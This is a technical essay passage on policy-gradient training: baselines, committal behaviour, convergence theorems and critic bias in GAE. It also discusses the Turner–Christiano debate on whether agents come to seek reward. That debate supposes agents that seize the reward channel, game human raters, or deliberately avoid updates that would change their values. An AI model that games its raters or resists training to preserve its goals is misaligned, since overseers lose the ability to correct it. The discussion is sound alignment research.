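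Even without these departures, the two schemes have equal average updates only when they start from the same policy, and real training takes one step and then samples from the policy that results. After one step of size 1 from even odds, the raw-reward model writes "wedding" with probability 0.73 or 0.38, depending on which word it happened to write. The model with a baseline of 0.75 has a probability of 0.56 either way. The average update at the next step is then about 0.108 for the first model and 0.123 for the second, so the two are no longer equal. Smaller steps or larger batches bring both models closer to the path of the exact gradient, which no baseline affects. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that a baseline has no effect on exact gradients but can play a major role when the program estimates them from samples. In Chung and colleagues' experiments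 on a problem with three actions, some runs settled permanently on a worse action under one baseline, while every run found the best action under another whose gradients were equally noisy.

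## Can the choice of baseline change which policy is learned?

The choice of baseline can change which policy is learned, at least in small problems and under some update rules. The clearest evidence comes from *bandits*, tasks with a single state and a single step in which each action has its own reward. Bandits are simple enough for researchers to prove which policy training ends with.

### The textbook view

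Textbooks usually present the baseline as a way of reducing the noise in the gradient, "affecting only its variance" in the words of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). The standard analysis of noisy gradient ascent seems to support this. If $g$ is the sampled gradient, one step of size $\alpha$ improves the expected return on average by at least

$$\Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[g]$$

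where $L$ limits how sharply the slope of $J$ can change. The baseline does not affect the average gradient, so it enters this formula only through the variance. Two baselines with the same variance get the same guarantee.

The usual baseline, the policy's true value, does not always reduce noise in the gradient. *ABC* (2026) analyses a bandit with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0. Once the policy takes the better action more than two-thirds of the time, subtracting the value makes the gradient noisier than using no baseline. When the policy takes that action nine times in ten, the variance is 64 times as large. If the value is still a good baseline at that stage, it must be for a reason other than noise reduction.

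### Equal noise, different results

Chung and colleagues tested the textbook view by comparing baselines that give the gradient the same variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at $b^*$, so $b^* + \epsilon$ and $b^* - \epsilon$ raise it by the same amount. If variance were all that mattered, these two baselines should work equally well.

Their main experiments used the *natural policy gradient*. An ordinary gradient step is limited by how far the weights move, and a natural gradient step by how far the action probabilities move. For a softmax policy with one logit per action, the rule is simple. After sampling action $a$, the program adds

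$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}$$

to that action's logit and leaves the other logits alone. In plain REINFORCE the change in the logit is instead proportional to $1 - \pi(a)$, so it shrinks to nothing as the policy becomes certain of an action. The natural gradient has no such brake.

The test problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy took the best action about 0.6% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst one 88%. Chung and colleagues plotted fifteen runs for each baseline, with a step size of 0.025. With the baseline set 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the middle action. With the baseline 0.5 above $b^*$, every run reached the best action, although more slowly. Some runs with $b^*$ itself also ended on the middle action, whereas every run with the true value as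 the baseline found the best one.

The starting point and the step size both affect these results. When training began with all three actions equally likely, the $b^*$ and value baselines both did very well, and only the low baseline still produced failures. Smaller steps also weakened the baseline's effect.

### How a low baseline makes a policy commit

Chung and colleagues call the behaviour under a low baseline *committal*. Take the model that ends a sentence with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. Suppose it starts at even odds and is trained using the natural gradient with no baseline and a step size of 1. If it first writes "party", the multiplier is positive, so the probability of "party" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If it keeps writing "party", the probability rises to 0.84, then 0.91, then 0.94. Each repetition adds at least 0.5 to the logit, so the probability of "wedding"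 shrinks exponentially. Multiplying the probabilities of "party" at every step, including the initial 0.50, gives a chance of about 24% that the model never writes "wedding", even though its reward is twice as high.

A high baseline has the opposite effect. If the program subtracts more than the reward it has just observed, the multiplier is negative and the action just taken becomes less likely, so the model tries other actions more often. This can slow learning, but it makes the policy less likely to get stuck. With the value of 0.75 as the baseline, the first update lowers the probability of "party" to 0.38 whichever word the model writes.

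The average first update is the same in all these cases, as the invariance proof implies. But the signs of individual updates differ, so the policy that produces the next sample differs too.

Chung and colleagues also proved that such failures can be permanent. In a bandit with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0, a policy trained by natural gradient with any fixed negative baseline has a positive probability of taking the worse action forever. They ran 100 training runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action. For baselines of the form $b^* + \epsilon$, training can end on the worse action if $\epsilon$ is below −1, and converges to the better one if $\epsilon$ is between −1 and 1. If $\epsilon$ is 1 or above, the policy will at some point come arbitrarily close to always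 choosing the better action, but the proof does not show that it stays there.

They prove that even the minimum-variance baseline, $b^*$, can lead to permanent failure in the three-action problem. For the natural gradient, $b^*$ is an average of the rewards weighted by $1/\pi(a)$, so the rarest action has the most influence. Suppose the policy takes the best action 5% of the time, the middle one 94% and the worst one 1%. Then $b^*$ is about 0.17, close to the worst action's reward of 0. Sampling the middle action gives a multiplier of $0.7 - 0.17 = +0.53$, which makes that action even more common. The multiplier would be slightly negative if the baseline were the value, 0.708.

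A baseline anywhere between the best and second-best rewards, such as 0.85, avoids the problem. The best action then has a positive multiplier and the others have negative ones, so every sample makes the best action more likely. Training reaches the optimal policy with probability 1 even though this baseline has a larger variance. Setting it requires knowing the best action's approximate reward, so it is more useful as a counterexample than as a training method.

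### Committal rate and the value baseline

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a measurable quantity. Imagine that the program happens to sample the same action $a$ at every step. The *committal rate* measures how fast the probability of all the other actions would then disappear:

$$\kappa = \sup\Big\{q \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\,q}\,\big[1 - \pi_t(a)\big] < \infty\Big\}$$

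The rate is 1 if the other actions' total probability falls like $1/t$, 2 if it falls like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it falls exponentially, as it did for "wedding".

The chance of sampling $a$ forever is $\pi_1(a) \times \pi_2(a) \times \pi_3(a) \cdots$, which is above zero only if the other actions' probabilities have a finite sum over time. A rate of 1 is the dividing line because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so a policy that commits at this speed must eventually try another action. The sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, so a policy that commits at that speed may never try one.

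When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, and Mei and colleagues proved that it has a positive probability of converging to any of the actions. With exact gradients, the same method reaches the best action exponentially fast. They argue that, in general, an algorithm that learns only from its own samples can converge to the best policy with certainty only at a rate no faster than $1/t$, and that any faster algorithm must sometimes fail.

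*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that subtracting the true value lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. As the policy concentrates on one action, its value approaches that action's reward, so the update's multiplier (reward minus value) approaches zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is never more than $1 - \pi(a)$, the probability of choosing any other action. Repeating the action $t$ times adds only about $\log t$ to its logit, instead of an amount proportional to $t$, and the other actions' probability falls no faster than $1/t$, so the model eventually samples a better action. As that action becomes more common, the value rises above the reward of the previously dominant action, which then has a negative multiplier and becomes less likely.

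With this baseline, training reaches the best policy with probability 1, and the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof extends to tasks with many states if episodes can start in any of them. The variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without the baseline, so variance does not explain the improvement.

This is the clearest theoretical case that the choice of baseline can change which policy is learned. With the same rewards and update rule, the baseline determines whether training can end on the wrong policy. This case also supports the view that using the advantage makes training a *more* reliable search for reward.

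Convergence can also take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The initial policy took the second-best action 88% of the time. The policy's average reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before the policy moved to the best action. A developer who stopped earlier would have deployed a policy that preferred the second-best action, despite the theorem's guarantee of eventual convergence.

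These proofs use the true value as the baseline rather than a learned critic's estimate. When rewards are noisy, the proof also needs a step size that depends on the action's true average reward, which is unavailable in real training. Mei, Zhong and colleagues later called the baseline "unrealistic" in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023).

### When the data come from an older policy

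So far the policy has learned from its own samples, but developers often reuse samples from an older copy of a language model because generating and scoring new answers is slow. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied how the baseline affects learning when training does not correct for the age of these samples. They used REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline $V$ on samples from a fixed older policy $\mu$.

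For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, the average change in the logit of answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big) \;-\; \big(V^\mu - V\big)\,\pi(y)$$

where $V^\mu$ is the older policy's average reward. The first term is a constant push that depends on how often the old policy gave the answer and how good it was. The second is a brake that strengthens as the new policy adopts the answer. The brake works only if $V$ is below $V^\mu$. At $V = V^\mu$ it disappears, and the answer with the strongest push takes all the probability. Above $V^\mu$ the second term speeds up commitment, and the final policy can depend on where training started.

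The table applies Arnal and colleagues' formula for the final policy to three answers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.

| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Trained with baseline −1 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Trained with baseline 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Trained with baseline 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.72 |
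| Trained with baseline 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Each baseline leads to a different final policy, even when averages are exact. The differences grow if the developer uses each trained policy to generate the next round of data. With a baseline of 0, the probability of the best answer reaches about 0.88 after ten rounds. With a baseline of 0.45, the best answer disappears in the first round and cannot come back. A baseline of −1 keeps the best answer but improves the policy slowly.

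Arnal and colleagues saw the same threshold in a bandit with 100 actions, where the older policy's average reward was about 0.54. With a baseline below that average, the final policy still used many actions, but with a baseline at or above it, the policy used only one and did not recover after 40 rounds of retraining.

They then trained two openly available language models, Llama 8B and Qwen 3B, on mathematics problems. For each problem, the program sampled eight answers and used their mean reward plus a small shift as the baseline. Every 250 steps, it replaced the model that generated the answers. With no shift, accuracy fell sharply in all seven Llama 8B runs. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, on a scale where a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, made training more stable.

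When a policy learns from old data, a high baseline is the risky choice, the reverse of what Chung and colleagues found for a policy that learns from its own samples. In their setting, a low baseline is risky because an action that becomes more likely also appears more often in the data. Old data do not change with the policy, so this feedback is absent. A high baseline is risky there because training keeps penalising bad answers from the old data long after the new policy has stopped giving them. Whether to set the baseline high or low therefore depends on where the data come from.

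*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) confirms that the effect also depends on leaving out importance weights, the probability ratios that remove the baseline from the average gradient. For bandits, Chung and colleagues proved the stronger result that the natural gradient with importance weights converges to the best action under any bounded baseline, provided the sampling policy keeps trying every action often enough.

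*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) both treat lowering the baseline as adding imitation of the older model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* also identifies when training on old data leaves an already optimal policy unchanged. One way to achieve this is to weight whole episodes, but the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with episode length. The other is to penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model and use a baseline equal to the best achievable value, including the penalty. The mean reward of a group of answers, also including the penalty, meets this condition when the policy is optimal.

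Lowering the baseline from there shifts the final policy slightly towards the old data, but it also makes training more cautious about answers that the data rarely contain. With this shift, the trained policy is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas the guarantee without it requires data that cover every candidate policy. The proof assumes that each action has a predictable result, which is true of adding a word to a text but not of most physical tasks.

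There is still little evidence that the lower baseline improves language models. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO on seven sets of mathematics problems. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4, with asymmetric REINFORCE scoring higher on four sets and lower on three. GRPO also clips its updates, so the baseline is not the only difference between the two methods.

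### How far do these results reach?

The permanent failures that Chung and colleagues and Mei and colleagues proved occur under the natural gradient. Plain REINFORCE commits to an action more slowly. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that in a bandit it reaches the best action with probability 1 without a baseline, even with a constant step size, provided the step is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to a constant step of any size. The earlier proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, which rules out cases like the robot's two equally good routes round the bed. In a bandit with one best action, then, plain REINFORCE does not support the outcome claim in the limit.

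The choice of baseline may still change which policy is learned in training runs of realistic length. When Chung and colleagues repeated the three-action experiment with the ordinary gradient, some runs with the low baseline had not found the best action by the end.

The evidence from tasks with many steps is experimental and less consistent. Chung and colleagues tested an agent in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. Over 50 runs with the natural gradient, lower baselines on average made the policy deterministic sooner and often left it with a lower return. With the baseline 1 below $b^*$, the agent became stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns, but the policy did not fully converge to the best route.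 With the ordinary gradient, raising and lowering the baseline by the same fixed amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the higher baseline again produced more exploration but reduced the return. They write that they do not fully understand why the two methods differ.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to PPO. Mei, Dai and colleagues describe the natural gradient as the prototype for PPO, which suggests that PPO could also commit too early. But PPO subtracts a critic's estimate, limits how much each batch can change an action's probability, and averages over many samples. The proofs of failure concern a lookup table updated after every sample, and none of them covers a neural network in which changing behaviour in one state also changes it in others.

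## Do convergence guarantees make the distinction irrelevant?

One argument that the difference between reward and advantage doesn't matter relies on convergence guarantees. If advantage-scaled updates provably end at a policy with the highest possible expected return, then the reward function determines where training ends, and the advantages affect only how it gets there. Two developers with different critics would see different learning curves but deploy equally good policies. Anyone trying to predict the finished agent could study the reward function and ignore the record of updates.

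Theorems of this kind exist, and how far they support the reply depends on their conditions.

### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the first global guarantee for softmax policy gradient. It covers a policy stored as a table, with a separate logit for each action in each state. The training program must follow the exact gradient instead of a sampled estimate, and episodes must have some chance of starting in every state. The step size can be at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, which is one eight-millionth when the discount factor is 0.99. Under these conditions,

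$$V^{(t)}(s) \to V^\star(s) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

for every state $s$, where $V^{(t)}$ is the value after $t$ steps and $V^\star$ is the highest value any policy can achieve.

This is hard to prove because the gradient for a logit is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, so it nearly vanishes whenever the policy is almost certain of an action, even a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues first show that no state's value ever falls from one step to the next, so the values converge. They then suppose that some action still has a positive advantage in the limit. Since the gradient goes to zero, that action's probability must also go to zero, which requires some of the state's logits to grow without bound. They derive a contradiction from this growth.

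The theorem gives no speed. Mei and colleagues supplied one in 2020. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\, t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. If training starts with all $K$ actions equally likely, the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$. For tasks with many states the rate is the same, but the constant also grows with the number of states and with $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is a trillion when $\gamma = 0.99$.

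The constant can be enormous even when training starts from equal odds. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state on which exact softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\, |\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, on a scale where each reward lies between −1 and 1. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The starting policy is uniform and episodes start in every state equally often, so neither a bad start nor a neglected state is to blame.

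The delay comes from a chain of states, each of which takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and continuing to count every second state, the next two take at least 5.6 million and 13 billion. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, attributes the slowness to the policy giving the best action a probability close to zero.

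The natural policy gradient does not have this problem when the gradients are exact. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.07$, that is about 286,000 steps.

### A best action that stays rare

A policy can satisfy the theorem and still favour the wrong action for a whole training run. In one example, a bandit has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy initially takes the second-best action almost every time. Its average reward is 0.8911.

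| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit gradient | Probability after one average step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | +0.109 | +0.0001 | 0.00099 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.989 | +0.009 | +0.0088 | 0.9892 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.010 | −0.891 | −0.0089 | 0.0098 |

The best action has an advantage twelve times that of the second-best, but the policy takes it only once in a thousand tries. Its logit therefore rises one eightieth as fast as the second-best action's, and its probability falls. It keeps falling as long as the policy is moving probability away from the worst action, and most of that probability goes to the second-best.

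When training follows the average update with steps of size 1, the probability of the best action falls to a minimum of about 0.00007 after about 40,000 steps. The best action becomes the most common one only after roughly 155,000 steps. For nearly all of that time, the average reward stays at about 0.90 and the learning curve looks finished. At the minimum, a program that estimated the gradient from samples would sample the best action about once in 14,000 tries.

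Mei and colleagues' bound holds throughout, but it is of little use here. With $c = 0.00007$, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after about 19 billion steps, compared with 4,500 from a uniform start. The start also made a large difference in their own simulation, which used rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. One run began with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 and was close to the best policy after 100 steps. Another began with the first two probabilities swapped and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action.

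The example counts against simple predictions from either signal. The best action has both the highest reward and the highest advantage, yet training makes it rarer for 40,000 steps.

Exact natural gradient steps drop the factor $\pi(a)$ from the logit gradient, so each step of size 1 multiplies the odds of the best action against the second-best by $e^{0.1}$. The best action overtakes after about 69 steps. A better optimiser still doesn't make the distinction irrelevant, because the natural gradient loses its convergence guarantee once the program estimates it from samples without a baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* recovers the guarantee in its proof only by subtracting the state's value. We can't use that theorem to argue that baselines don't affect the endpoint, because the baseline is one of its premises.

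Another way to speed up training is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying unpredictable. Mei and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent then converges exponentially fast, but to a different policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. With $\tau = 0.1$, the final policy in the example takes the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. The endpoint therefore depends on $\tau$ as well as the reward function. Lowering $\tau$ brings this policy closer to the one reached without the bonus. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off in a second stage of training, though they leave open how best to reduce it gradually.

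### What is known for neural networks and PPO

In a neural network the logits share weights, so the program cannot adjust each one separately as it can in a table. The usual guarantee is then that training approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) proves such a result for a neural policy trained with REINFORCE, provided the program keeps every weight within a fixed range. A stationary point can be a poor policy. In the three-action example, the gradient's length is only about 0.00002 when the best action's probability is lowest, so that policy would pass most practical tests for convergence.

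*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes a bandit with four actions whose rewards the policy's features cannot represent exactly. The error is larger than the difference in reward between any two policies, so earlier theorems guarantee nothing, yet both the ordinary and the natural policy gradient reach the best action from any starting point. Convergence to the best action therefore doesn't require an exact fit to the rewards, at least when the gradients are exact. The outlook is less settled for models trained on human preferences. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that, without additional structural assumptions, its method has no guarantee of global convergence when the policy is parametrised rather than stored as a table.

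*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) notes that PPO has attracted much less theory than plain policy gradient, and adds a convergence proof. One of the earlier proofs it reviews requires action probabilities to stay away from zero. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes clipping and a critic that learns alongside the policy, both of which most proofs leave out. It too assumes that every relevant action keeps a fixed minimum probability, and it requires a smooth objective and a critic whose loss is well behaved near its minimum. The minimum probability matters most for the reply to the convergence argument, since the long delay in the three-action example occurs because the best action becomes rarer and rarer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves global convergence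 for a version of PPO without clipping, again under assumptions about the policy.

A large language model need not satisfy any of these assumptions, and its developers stop after a limited number of updates. The strong form of the reply therefore extrapolates from results for tabular and simplified policies. That may be reasonable, since training does raise reward in practice, but reward can rise and still stop at 0.90 instead of 1.

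### Rewards the agent never finds

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner anticipated the appeal to convergence. In his example, value iteration finds a drug on the other side of the world. The algorithm keeps a value estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states, so the drug's high value spreads from state to state until it reaches the agent's current one. Turner argues that if convergence theorems described real learners, a person's learning algorithm could force them to become an addict.

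But a real AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and Turner thinks an agent may never try seizing control of its own reward. He concludes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

The theory of policy gradients supports the first half of this argument. Agarwal and colleagues note that if only a few states give reward and the policy never visits them, its gradient is zero, however far it is from the best policy. They give an example with a chain of $H+2$ states in which the agent starts at one end. In every state, the policy's probability of taking the right action is positive but less than 1/4, so it can still reach the reward. For $H = 600$, the gradient is nevertheless smaller than $10^{-71}$, while the policy's return is at least 75 below the best. Even a computer working with exact gradients would treat that gradient as zero. Algorithms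 designed to explore systematically solve this chain quickly, so the failure comes from following the gradient rather than from the task itself.

"Even in spirit" goes too far, though. Among the things a policy does regularly, updates on average favour whatever brings more return, and the theorems describe that tendency fairly well. Turner's own advice depends on this tendency. When an imagined objector asks what would happen if an AI accidentally hit its reward button early in training, he answers that developers should keep the button out of reach until the AI can model the consequences of pressing it, a precaution that makes sense only if a press would be reinforced.

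### The raspberry and the blueberry

In a comment under the essay, Turner described an agent that avoids a reward on purpose, whereas the drug is out of reach by accident. The agent has learned to go for raspberries, although a blueberry would bring more reward. It can foresee that eating the blueberry would trigger an update that made it go for blueberries instead. Because it currently cares about raspberries, it leaves the blueberry alone, and training never gets the sample needed to change it.

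Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the effects of its own updates must have a model of the world, and that such a model would also predict the higher reward for eating the blueberry. He argued that any sensible model-based agent would therefore eat it, other things being equal, and was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would do so. He granted that people often avoid drugs for something like Turner's reason, but said this is because pleasure is only part of what people pursue and their long-term planning aims more at keeping their options open.

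Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry, so an agent could notice how its values drift without planning for reward. He expected an AI to care about reward as a secondary value. He said the blueberry example showed one sufficient condition for training to miss the global maximum, but he was not sure how often that condition would hold.

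Who is right depends on how the agent chooses between predicted outcomes. EfficientZero scores its plans by predicted reward, so Cannell would probably win that bet, but we would learn little from the result about agents that choose differently. A policy network trained by PPO has no component that must rank plans by reward. It might learn to predict both its reward and its updates and still choose on some other basis, as a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasant and decline it. Neither commenter offered evidence on whether training produces such networks.

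To be safe, Turner's agent would also have to avoid blueberries almost perfectly, or recognise the danger after its first mistake and become more careful faster than training makes it less careful. Suppose raspberries give a reward of 1 and blueberries 10, and the agent eats a blueberry by mistake once in a thousand choices. The advantage of that mistake is about 9, and with a step size of 0.1 a single update raises the probability of eating a blueberry from 0.001 to 0.006. A few more mistakes would make it a habit. A critic that expected raspberries would not protect the agent's values here, because the advantage is large when the reward far exceeds what the critic expected.

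### Is higher reward enough to select a policy?

Paul Christiano's objection to the essay does not need a convergence theorem. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select a policy that seeks reward over time. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

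Suppose the tidying robot's reward comes from a camera above the basket, and the camera also counts a sock hanging over the rim. A robot that aims for whatever the camera counts can save a second on some throws and fit in an extra sock before the episode ends. It doesn't have to explore far to discover this, since ordinary clumsy throws will sometimes leave a sock on the rim. Turner's drug example doesn't address cases like this.

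Turner answered partly by arguing that selecting for something doesn't in general produce an agent that aims at it. His example was evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that try to maximise it. Christiano found the comparison weak because much more goes on in a human brain than a search for policies with high reward.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described another way training could fail to make an agent want reward. Reward and task completion may go together in the agent's first examples, so it may come to want either or both. If it comes to want only task completion, and is by then capable and aware of its situation, it can avoid cases where the two diverge. Richard Ngo added that the agent need not avoid them deliberately, because an agent that explores incompletely may acquire other goals before training converges.

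Lukas Finnveden proposed that Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task completion agree almost everywhere and differ only in rare, extreme situations, such as the AI taking over the reward channel. It is less plausible if they constantly differ in small ways. For instance, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

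In the three-action bandit, the pressure from a small difference in reward can be very weak. If the second-best action earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, the best action would need about 16.5 million steps to overtake it, compared with 155,000, because the waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. That favours Ngo's point about what an agent learns before convergence. But the bandit updates one choice in isolation. In a network, thousands of different tasks could each slightly reinforce a general habit of working out what the rater wants, while a task-specific skill is reinforced only by its own task. Turner himself raises this possibility in the essay, writing that a broad curriculum may reinforce reward-based thinking from many directions at once. No theorem establishes how this accumulation across tasks balances against the weak pressure from small differences.

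The argument between Turner and his critics is mostly about which actions the agent samples and how its habits generalise. Replacing reward with advantage as the multiplier would not settle it, because the blueberry, the sock on the rim and the drug don't affect the policy through either signal until the agent tries them or something similar.

### What maximal return leaves open

If training did reach the highest possible return, the theorems would determine how much reward the agent gets on average from the starting states used in training, but not always what it does. For example, any mixture of the robot's two equally good routes round the bed is optimal. Mei and colleagues prove that when actions tie like this, the *total* probability of the best actions approaches 1. How that total divides among them depends on the starting policy and on the updates along the way, including their baseline.

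The guarantee can fail if the condition on starting states is not met. Mei and colleagues give an example with a separate bandit for each state, in which an episode never leaves the state where it begins. If no episode starts in some state, the gradient for its logits is zero, and the policy there can remain bad forever while training reaches the best possible return everywhere else. If a robot with a table of logits trained only in bedrooms, it would behave in a kitchen as it did before training. A robot with a neural network would behave differently, because training in bedrooms would change weights that also determine what it does in kitchens. We could not predict that behaviour from its return in the bedrooms.

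The strongest guarantees also apply to tabular agents, from which we can learn the least about values. A table holds one number for each action in each state, and nothing in it could represent socks, cameras or reward. In a network, several goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour during training, so even a proof that PPO always finds the maximum would not test the values claim. It would, however, be strong evidence against the outcome claim wherever the best policy is unique and training runs long enough to reach it.

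## What happens when the critic is wrong?

Most actor-critic methods bootstrap, so the critic's errors can bias the average update. Such an error can reinforce an action that brings no reward.

### How far the program trusts the critic

PPO usually gets its advantage estimates from *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. For each step, the program adds up the TD errors from that step onward and gives later ones less weight:

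$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the advantage estimate depends more on the critic when $\lambda$ is lower. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first TD error counts, so everything beyond the next reward comes from the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's estimates for later states cancel, leaving the full return minus $\hat V(s_t)$, so the critic acts only as a baseline. Lowering $\lambda$ usually makes the advantage estimate less noisy, but Schulman and colleagues show that it adds bias if the critic is inaccurate.

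A language model usually receives a reward only at the end of its answer. With no discounting, and a reward $R$ for the last token (the action at step $T-1$), the formula becomes

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t-1} R \;-\; \hat V(s_t)$$

At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, $R$ has a weight of less than 1% for any token 90 or more places before the last, and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 places before it. Far from the end of a long answer, the update therefore depends almost entirely on whether the critic's estimates rise or fall over the next few dozen tokens.

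### Reinforcement with no reward

Take a task in which every reward is 0 and there is no discounting. From the start, the agent can go to the end directly or by way of a middle state. The critic correctly values the start and the end at 0 but wrongly values the middle state at 1. The two TD errors on the longer route are

$$\delta_0 = 0 + 1 - 0 = +1, \qquad \delta_1 = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$$

GAE therefore gives the first action an advantage of $1 - \lambda$, while going directly to the end has an advantage of 0. When $\lambda$ is below 1, training makes the detour more likely solely because of the critic's error, even though the detour brings no reward.

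The second action on the detour gets −1 at every $\lambda$, but this doesn't undo the first update. Every action in the middle state gets the same penalty, so its effect on the update there averages to zero, as with any baseline.

The detour is reinforced until the critic's error is corrected. Each visit to the middle state is followed by a return of 0, so the critic's estimate for that state falls from 1 towards 0, and the credit for the detour shrinks with it. The table shows the average update, starting from even odds and using the same small step size for the policy's logits and the critic's estimates.

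| $\lambda$ | Initial credit for starting the detour | Final probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

How fast the critic learns also matters. At $\lambda = 0$, the agent ends up taking the detour with probability 0.95 when the critic learns ten times more slowly than the policy, and with probability 0.52 when it learns ten times faster.

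Once the critic is right, every advantage is 0, and the preference for the detour remains because both routes earn the same reward. Two agents with the same reward function can thus end with different policies because their critics had different initial value estimates. This supports the outcome claim for equally good routes. If the direct route earned a little more, later training would reverse the preference, provided the agent kept trying both routes and the critic kept learning. An error that further training cannot correct is more serious. Schulman and colleagues warn that biased gradients can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

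Treating each TD error as a modified reward also explains the bias. In the example, the critic adds a bonus of 1 for entering the middle state and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. At $\lambda = 1$ the two cancel. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the penalty counts for only 0.95 in the first action's advantage estimate, leaving a bonus of 0.05. In the same way, a critic that overrated holding a sock could reinforce the tidying robot for picking up socks it never puts away.

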